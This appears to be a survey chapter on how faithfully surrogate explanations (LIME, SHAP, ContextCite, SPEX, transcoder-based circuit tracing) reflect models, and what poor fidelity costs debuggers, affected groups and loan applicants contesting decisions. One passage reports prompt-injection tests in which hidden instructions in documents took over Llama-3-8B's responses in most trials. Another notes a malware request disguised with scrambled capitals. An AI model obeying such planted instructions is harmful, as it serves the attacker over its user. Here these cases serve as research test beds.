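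Sarpong and Commey's own example, which uses TreeSHAP to explain a credit-risk model, shows the difficulty. Its evidence of faithfulness is an infidelity of 0.012 under small Gaussian noise. (It reports no measure of stability, although item 9 requires one.) Since the model outputs a probability of default, 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points, which a lender might consider large. The measure also treats the attributions as slopes, while TreeSHAP compares the applicant with 1,000 reference records. A more relevant test would replace groups of the applicant's features with values from those records and check whether the attributions predict the change in risk.

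## Whether simple surrogates fit large language models

Linear surrogates fit large language models (LLMs) only moderately well. In the most detailed published comparison, they usually accounted for less than half of the variation in a model's output when random parts of the prompt were missing. Adding interactions between parts of the prompt improves the fit but lengthens the explanation and requires much more computation. Researchers have also built surrogates for a model's internal computation. The fidelity objection changes for these surrogates, because they can match the model's output through different steps.

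### Switching off sentences in a prompt

Suppose an LLM answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. To find out which sentences the answer depends on, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete each sentence with a probability of one half and run the model on what remains. They don't ask for a new answer. Instead, they record the probability $p$ that the model would produce its original answer word for word. After repeating this with different random deletions, they fit a linear surrogate:

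$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ are the explanation. The left-hand side maps probabilities onto an unbounded scale, which suits a linear surrogate better. An outside auditor can use the method only if the model's provider reveals these probabilities.

In the Antarctica example, only two sentences mattered much, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each. The surrogate therefore fitted well after 32 perturbations, fewer than the number of sentences. So few were enough because the lasso sets most weights to zero, so the number needed depends mainly on how many sentences matter. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same design for the same reason.

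Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the fit mainly by rank correlation. They drew new perturbations, added up the weights of the remaining sentences in each, and checked whether these totals ranked the perturbations in the same order as the actual probabilities did. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite did better than attention weights, gradients and deleting one sentence at a time. But multiplying every weight by ten would not change the rank correlation, so a high score doesn't show that the surrogate predicts how far the probability would fall when sentences are removed.

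The ContextCite paper also tests the method on cases where the cause of the response is known, because an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document to take over the model's response. Of 100 such attacks on Llama-3-8B, 91 worked, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of those. This is good evidence that the method can find a single strong cause, but that is the easiest case for a linear surrogate.

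### A neighbourhood of half-empty prompts

ContextCite gives every perturbation equal weight, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues call its surrogate global. With 98 sentences, about 97 per cent of the perturbations are missing 39 to 59 of them. Almost none resemble the full prompt, so even an excellent fit is weak evidence of what would happen if someone deleted one sentence from it.

The difference matters when a prompt repeats itself. Suppose $k$ sentences all state the same fact, and the model gives its answer as long as at least one of them is present. Deleting any one of them from the full prompt changes nothing. In the surrogate, each sentence's weight is $1/2^{k-1}$ of the fact's full effect, and the best possible fit is

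$$R^2 = \frac{k}{2^k - 1}$$

With two copies of the fact, the fit is as good as for the AND example with equal weights. With five copies, each weight is a sixteenth of the full effect and R-squared is only 0.16. The lasso might then set all five weights to zero, and a user would conclude that the model had relied on its training when it had relied on the prompt.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to struggle with repeated information, and suggest testing each surrogate on a few held-out perturbations. This is sensible, but a small test could miss the problem. Only one perturbation in 32 omits all five sentences, so a test with ten perturbations has a 73 per cent chance of including no such case.

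Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. If a prompt says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Words depend on each other even more than sentences do, which may be why ContextCite's rank correlations were lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted words instead of sentences.

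### How much interactions add

A linear surrogate has no good way to represent "Her acting never fails to impress". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, point out that it gives "never" and "fails" positive weights, although the praise comes from the two words together. Their surrogate adds terms for sets of words or sentences:

$$\hat f(v) = \sum_{S} F(S)\,(-1)^{|S \cap v|}$$

where $|S \cap v|$ is the number of parts in the set $S$ that are present in the perturbed prompt. Each term therefore switches between plus and minus as parts of its set come and go. A linear surrogate is the special case in which no set has more than one part.

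If every perturbation is equally likely, these terms are uncorrelated, so the best linear surrogate misses exactly the variation due to interactions. In the AND example, interactions account for a third of the total variation.

A prompt with 100 parts has $2^{100}$ possible subsets of those parts, far too many to check. SPEX assumes that only a few subsets matter, and finds them by choosing its perturbations according to an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.

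Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with two question-answering datasets. They perturbed the prompts by switching off whole sentences in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and words in DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic. The table gives the surrogates' average R-squared on 10,000 new random perturbations of each prompt.

| Dataset | Parts in the prompt | LIME | Linear, equal weights | SPEX |
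|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 64–127 words | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
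| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Sampling noise does not explain the linear surrogates' low scores, because Kang and colleagues used at least 16,000 perturbations per prompt. The choice of kernel also made little difference, except on one group of HotpotQA prompts. SHAP did much worse, with a negative R-squared in five of the nine groups, which means that always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. However, Shapley values are meant to divide up an output, not to predict other outputs.

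Interactions raised R-squared by 0.04 to 0.49 over the equal-weights surrogate. SPEX may have missed interactions on long prompts, so the small gains there don't prove that interactions matter less. On HotpotQA prompts with 16 to 31 sentences, for example, a surrogate that included every pair and triple scored 0.72, slightly better than SPEX.

LIME's scores here fall within the range it achieved on tabular data for a neural network with four hidden layers. They are lower than its scores of 0.59 to 0.83 for DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The tasks and neighbourhoods differ too much for this comparison to show that larger models are harder to fit. All the scores for language models also come from prompts with about half their content missing, so they don't show how well any of these surrogates fits near the full prompt.

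### Fewer queries, but a long explanation

SPEX needs about 31,000 runs of the model to explain a prompt with 100 parts at the setting used in the table. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to roughly a tenth. It trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output on perturbed prompts, then converts the trees into the same kind of terms that SPEX uses. This works well if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when three words matter together, the pairs among them usually matter too. Butler and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of these smaller sets were also among the most important terms in DistilBERT and in a model that matches images with captions. The pattern is less certain for LLMs.

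Across four datasets, two of them tested with Llama models, ProxySPEX fitted about 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear surrogate. With more perturbations, the linear surrogate's fit stopped improving while ProxySPEX's continued to improve. Its trees did poorly when Butler and colleagues simulated non-hierarchical interactions.

ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to stay accurate, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than a list of single features. A person can check 200 terms one by one but could hardly keep them all in mind as an explanation.

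The terms can still suggest useful experiments. Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The problem's last sentence adds that pulling it might cause physical strain. The model answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time. According to SPEX, many words in that sentence counted against the correct answer, although the sentence should have made the question easier. Deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent.

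### Replacing part of the network

A developer with access to a model's internals can build a surrogate for the computation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for transformers in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each layer of a transformer typically has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

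Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs with millions of units, of which only a hundred or so are active on a typical token. Many of these units correspond to something a person can name, such as basketball or the word "digital". A unit takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For layer $\ell$,

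$$y^{\ell} = \sum_{j \le \ell} W^{j \to \ell} a^{j} + e^{\ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP's output, $a^{j}$ lists the activity of the units at layer $j$, and $W^{j \to \ell}$ converts that activity into contributions to layer $\ell$. The error term $e^{\ell}$ is whatever the units fail to reproduce. Training reduces the error while penalising the number of active units.

A replacement model runs on the units alone, without the error terms. For a small model with 18 layers, the best replacement had 10 million units and chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. These errors accumulate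 from layer to layer.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms back as constants and freeze the attention patterns. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model, which preserves the original MLP outputs. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms correct the difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

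The correction also leaves gaps in the explanation, because nobody can interpret an error term or trace its source. In one example, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. In another, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, so the surrogate could not show what had led to the refusal.

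A surrogate that freezes attention leaves out other steps in the model's computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the surrogate traces the answer to the letter B but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

A transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might still compute its outputs differently from the original network. Rudin made a similar point about surrogates that use different features from the black box. With transcoders, researchers can test for this by changing something inside the original network and checking whether the effects match the surrogate's predictions.

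Ameisen and colleagues tested a surrogate on the sum 36 + 59. It suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer separately. When they suppressed the units for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the size stayed about right, as the surrogate predicted. The model would get an 8 by adding the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the units for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

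In a broader test, the predicted influence of one unit on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first unit. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and worse still at predicting their size. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not by itself show that a surrogate is more faithful to the mechanism.

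The training penalty may be part of the cause. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a toy network whose workings were known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results, and common penalties on active units encouraged this. For example, a network might detect A and B together in its first layer and use that result to switch on C in its second. A single transcoder unit can detect A and B together and reproduce both layers' outputs directly. This takes one active unit instead of two, but the explanation omits the step from the first result to C.

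The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues describe one likely case, a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen. A separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven Copenhagen units in a row, while the cross-layer version collapsed them all into the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides any interaction between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" in the intermediate layers. Separate transcoders avoid this kind of shortcut but reproduce the model's outputs less well, so the surrogate that fits best could give a less accurate account of the model's steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat what their surrogates show as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model.

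## What poor fidelity costs the people who use explanations

A misleading explanation may waste only a few minutes of a developer's time. It does more harm when someone uses explanations to choose which model to deploy, or when a doctor uses one to decide whether to follow a prediction. It can do the most harm when a rejected loan applicant has no other basis for challenging the decision. Most of the evidence that imperfect explanations help people comes from debugging.

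### Finding a planted flaw

In the best-known user study of LIME, published in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

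At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This is a large change, but the design can't show how much of it LIME caused. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The students also never saw a good classifier, so explanations might have made them more suspicious of any model. Ribeiro and colleagues had also planted a single strong cue that is easy to recognise as irrelevant once highlighted.

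Their other main experiment measured success more objectively. Crowd workers compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many such words from the other's training data. The flawed classifier was more accurate than the cleaned one on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3 per cent against 69.0).

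The workers, who were not machine-learning experts, were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. In a follow-up, workers deleted words they thought a classifier should ignore. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

These are real benefits, since a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the wrong model. But the workers could succeed by preferring whichever classifier used sensible-looking words, a strategy that would fail against a model with a plausible-looking flaw. The task may not have required much fidelity, since workers also did well, though not as well as with LIME, when the explanations came from a simpler method that removes words greedily. The task also did not test whether people could predict a model's outputs. Participants in the Anchors study did this less precisely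 with linear explanations than with rules.

### Trusting the chart too much

Professional users can be misled too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, the SHAP software and a package for additive models. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

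The study did not include LIME, and its results pose a problem for Rudin as well as for defenders of surrogates. An additive model's curves describe the model exactly, yet people still misread them. Better fidelity alone therefore won't prevent misuse, although a careful reader can get the right answer from an exact chart but not from a surrogate that fits badly. The results also weaken Fleisher's defence of LIME as an idealisation, which works only if users know where the idealisation breaks down.

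Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay people misused explanation tools, trusted them too much and misjudged the model despite the extra information. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that models that are supposed to be readable can make people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes.

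### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which "bankruptcy" counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

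Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree by comparing six of them on tabular data, text and images. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random noise can't account for much of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both worked with patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with pixels, had one of 0.001.

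Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because the methods describe different neighbourhoods and measure different things. A user who knows this can pick the method that fits the question. To test how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners.

When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. In the husky experiment, the useful explanation highlighted snow, and somebody who expected the classifier to rely on the animal might have rejected it.

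Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements between explanations at work. Of the 14 respondents, seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. This suggests a problem, but the sample is too small to show how widespread it is.

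*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make the tools less frustrating, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness. For example, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME with equal weights agreed on the AND and OR examples, but all three gave the two different models the same scores.

### Whose explanations fit worst

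An average fidelity score can hide a poor fit for particular groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often LIME's surrogate put a person on the same side of the decision threshold as the model did, and compared the results by sex or race on four datasets. The table gives the gaps between groups in percentage points.

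| Prediction | Groups | Model | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| | | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| | | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 |
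| | | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| | | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps were small for logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can match well. For neural networks, they were large on two datasets and small on the other two. If the average agreement were 90 per cent, a shortfall of 21.4 points would mean that LIME's surrogate gave a different prediction from the model for nearly a third of the worst-off group, and those people would get explanations of decisions the model hadn't made.

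Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fit at the explained input, where SHAP always matches the model when it uses every feature, so they found no gaps in that case. Gaps appeared when they limited the number of features in the explanation, as software often does to make charts readable.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used different measures and got a different ranking. In one test of fidelity, they added slight noise to all the features outside an explanation's top five and measured how far the prediction moved. They also compared stability, consistency between runs, and the number of features with substantial scores. Of 162 combinations of method, measure, model and dataset, 30 (18.5 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference between groups. Out of 27 combinations each, Integrated Gradients had 9 such differences, SHAP had 8 and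 LIME had 3.

About 8 of the 162 tests would be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level, so some of the 30 significant results are probably real, but nobody can tell which. Eleven of the 30 concerned the number of features, and Dai and colleagues point out that such a difference may accurately reflect a model that uses more information about one group. The study provides no evidence that replacing LIME with SHAP would lead to more equal treatment of groups.

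Dai and colleagues describe how unequal explanations could do harm. Suppose a diagnostic model relies on the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for men but wrongly highlight fever and heart rate for women, doctors will overrule bad predictions for men and accept them for women. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated something similar for law-school admissions and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the accuracy of decisions. Their result depends on an assumption about how explanations affect an admissions officer, based on figures from a study of a different task, and they call for studies of real decisions.

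A more robust way of fitting LIME narrowed the fidelity gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets but didn't remove them. Anyone who reports a surrogate's average fidelity should therefore also report its fidelity for each group.

### Contesting a decision

Debugging is a cooperative use of explanations, in the terms of *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), because the person who produces the explanation and the person who reads it both want to find the fault. Explaining a refused loan is an adversarial use, because the bank produces the explanation and the applicant may use it against the bank.

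European law gives the applicant some rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations that use automated decision-making to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without the same binding force. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues concluded that the GDPR created no general right to an explanation.

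The EU's Court of Justice has since read the regulation broadly. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The final Act gives people affected by many of these systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. That right was not in the draft that Bordt and colleagues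 studied.

Neither law prescribes LIME, SHAP or any other method. Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations can't serve the laws' purpose, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision and the bank chooses among many defensible explanations. Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and model. On a credit dataset, a typical black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". Organisations can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

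An independent examiner could check the bank's explanation, but only by querying the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for men and women. This argument is persuasive when the examiner knows what to look for. Otherwise, an attribution might still suggest where to start, as it can for a developer, provided the examiner computes it independently.

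### An error somewhere nearby

Even an explanation given in good faith may not help an applicant overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider an applicant whose LIME explanation gives the size of the loan a positive coefficient. Asking for more money should not improve the chances of approval, so the applicant appears to have found a mistake in the model.

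They prove that this reasoning works only up to a point. Suppose that the applicant's intuition is correct, that LIME draws each feature independently, and that it stays within a limited distance of the applicant. If LIME's coefficient for feature $k$ is $w_k$ and has the wrong sign, the model must be wrong somewhere in that neighbourhood, provided that

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[(g(z) - f(z))^2\right] < w_k^2 \, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(z_k)$$

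The left side is the same squared disagreement that Burger used, here over the neighbourhood $\pi$. The right side measures how much feature $k$ makes the surrogate's output vary there. If the coefficient is 0.02 per £1,000 and loan sizes in the neighbourhood have a standard deviation of £2,000, the right side is 0.04 squared, so the surrogate's typical error must be below 4 percentage points. If the error is larger, the strange coefficient may come from the surrogate's poor fit rather than from the model. This is a demanding condition, since LIME's typical error on similar real people in Burger's census experiment was about 13 points.

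Even if the surrogate fits well, the applicant has a weak case. The theorem shows that some probability near the applicant is wrong, but most models have errors somewhere, and this one may be in the prediction for a different, hypothetical person and may be too small to change any decision. Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. If a bank refuses one applicant and would approve an almost identical one, it may have made a mistake, but the mistake could be approving the second applicant rather than refusing the first.

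Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. For example, a bank might have recorded someone else's debt under an applicant's name. A counterfactual about income would be true, and useful if the applicant planned to reapply, but it wouldn't reveal the mistaken debt.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

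Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people other evidence, such as their own data and a limited number of queries to the model. An applicant who finds the false debt can correct it and rerun the model. If the decision changes, the bank can defend its refusal only by questioning the data or its own model. Huang and Grote likewise propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals.

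Applicants should also be able to submit facts that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes or the document's version history. Even a faithful explanation of the software could not supply this evidence.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 40 would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse. Whatever the right decision is, at least 40 of the models are wrong. The disagreement is a strong reason for a human to review the case, but it doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake, because the 60 models may be right.

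Freiesleben and colleagues interpret the GDPR as arguably giving people rights to all this evidence already, but this is not settled law. They acknowledge that banks may object to the cost of training many models and answering every submission, and may fear that queries would expose trade secrets. They reply that an organisation that can't support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. The objections are also weaker against some of the proposals than others. Showing applicants their data and running a few corrected versions costs far less than training 100 models, and it targets errors that applicants are often well placed to prove.
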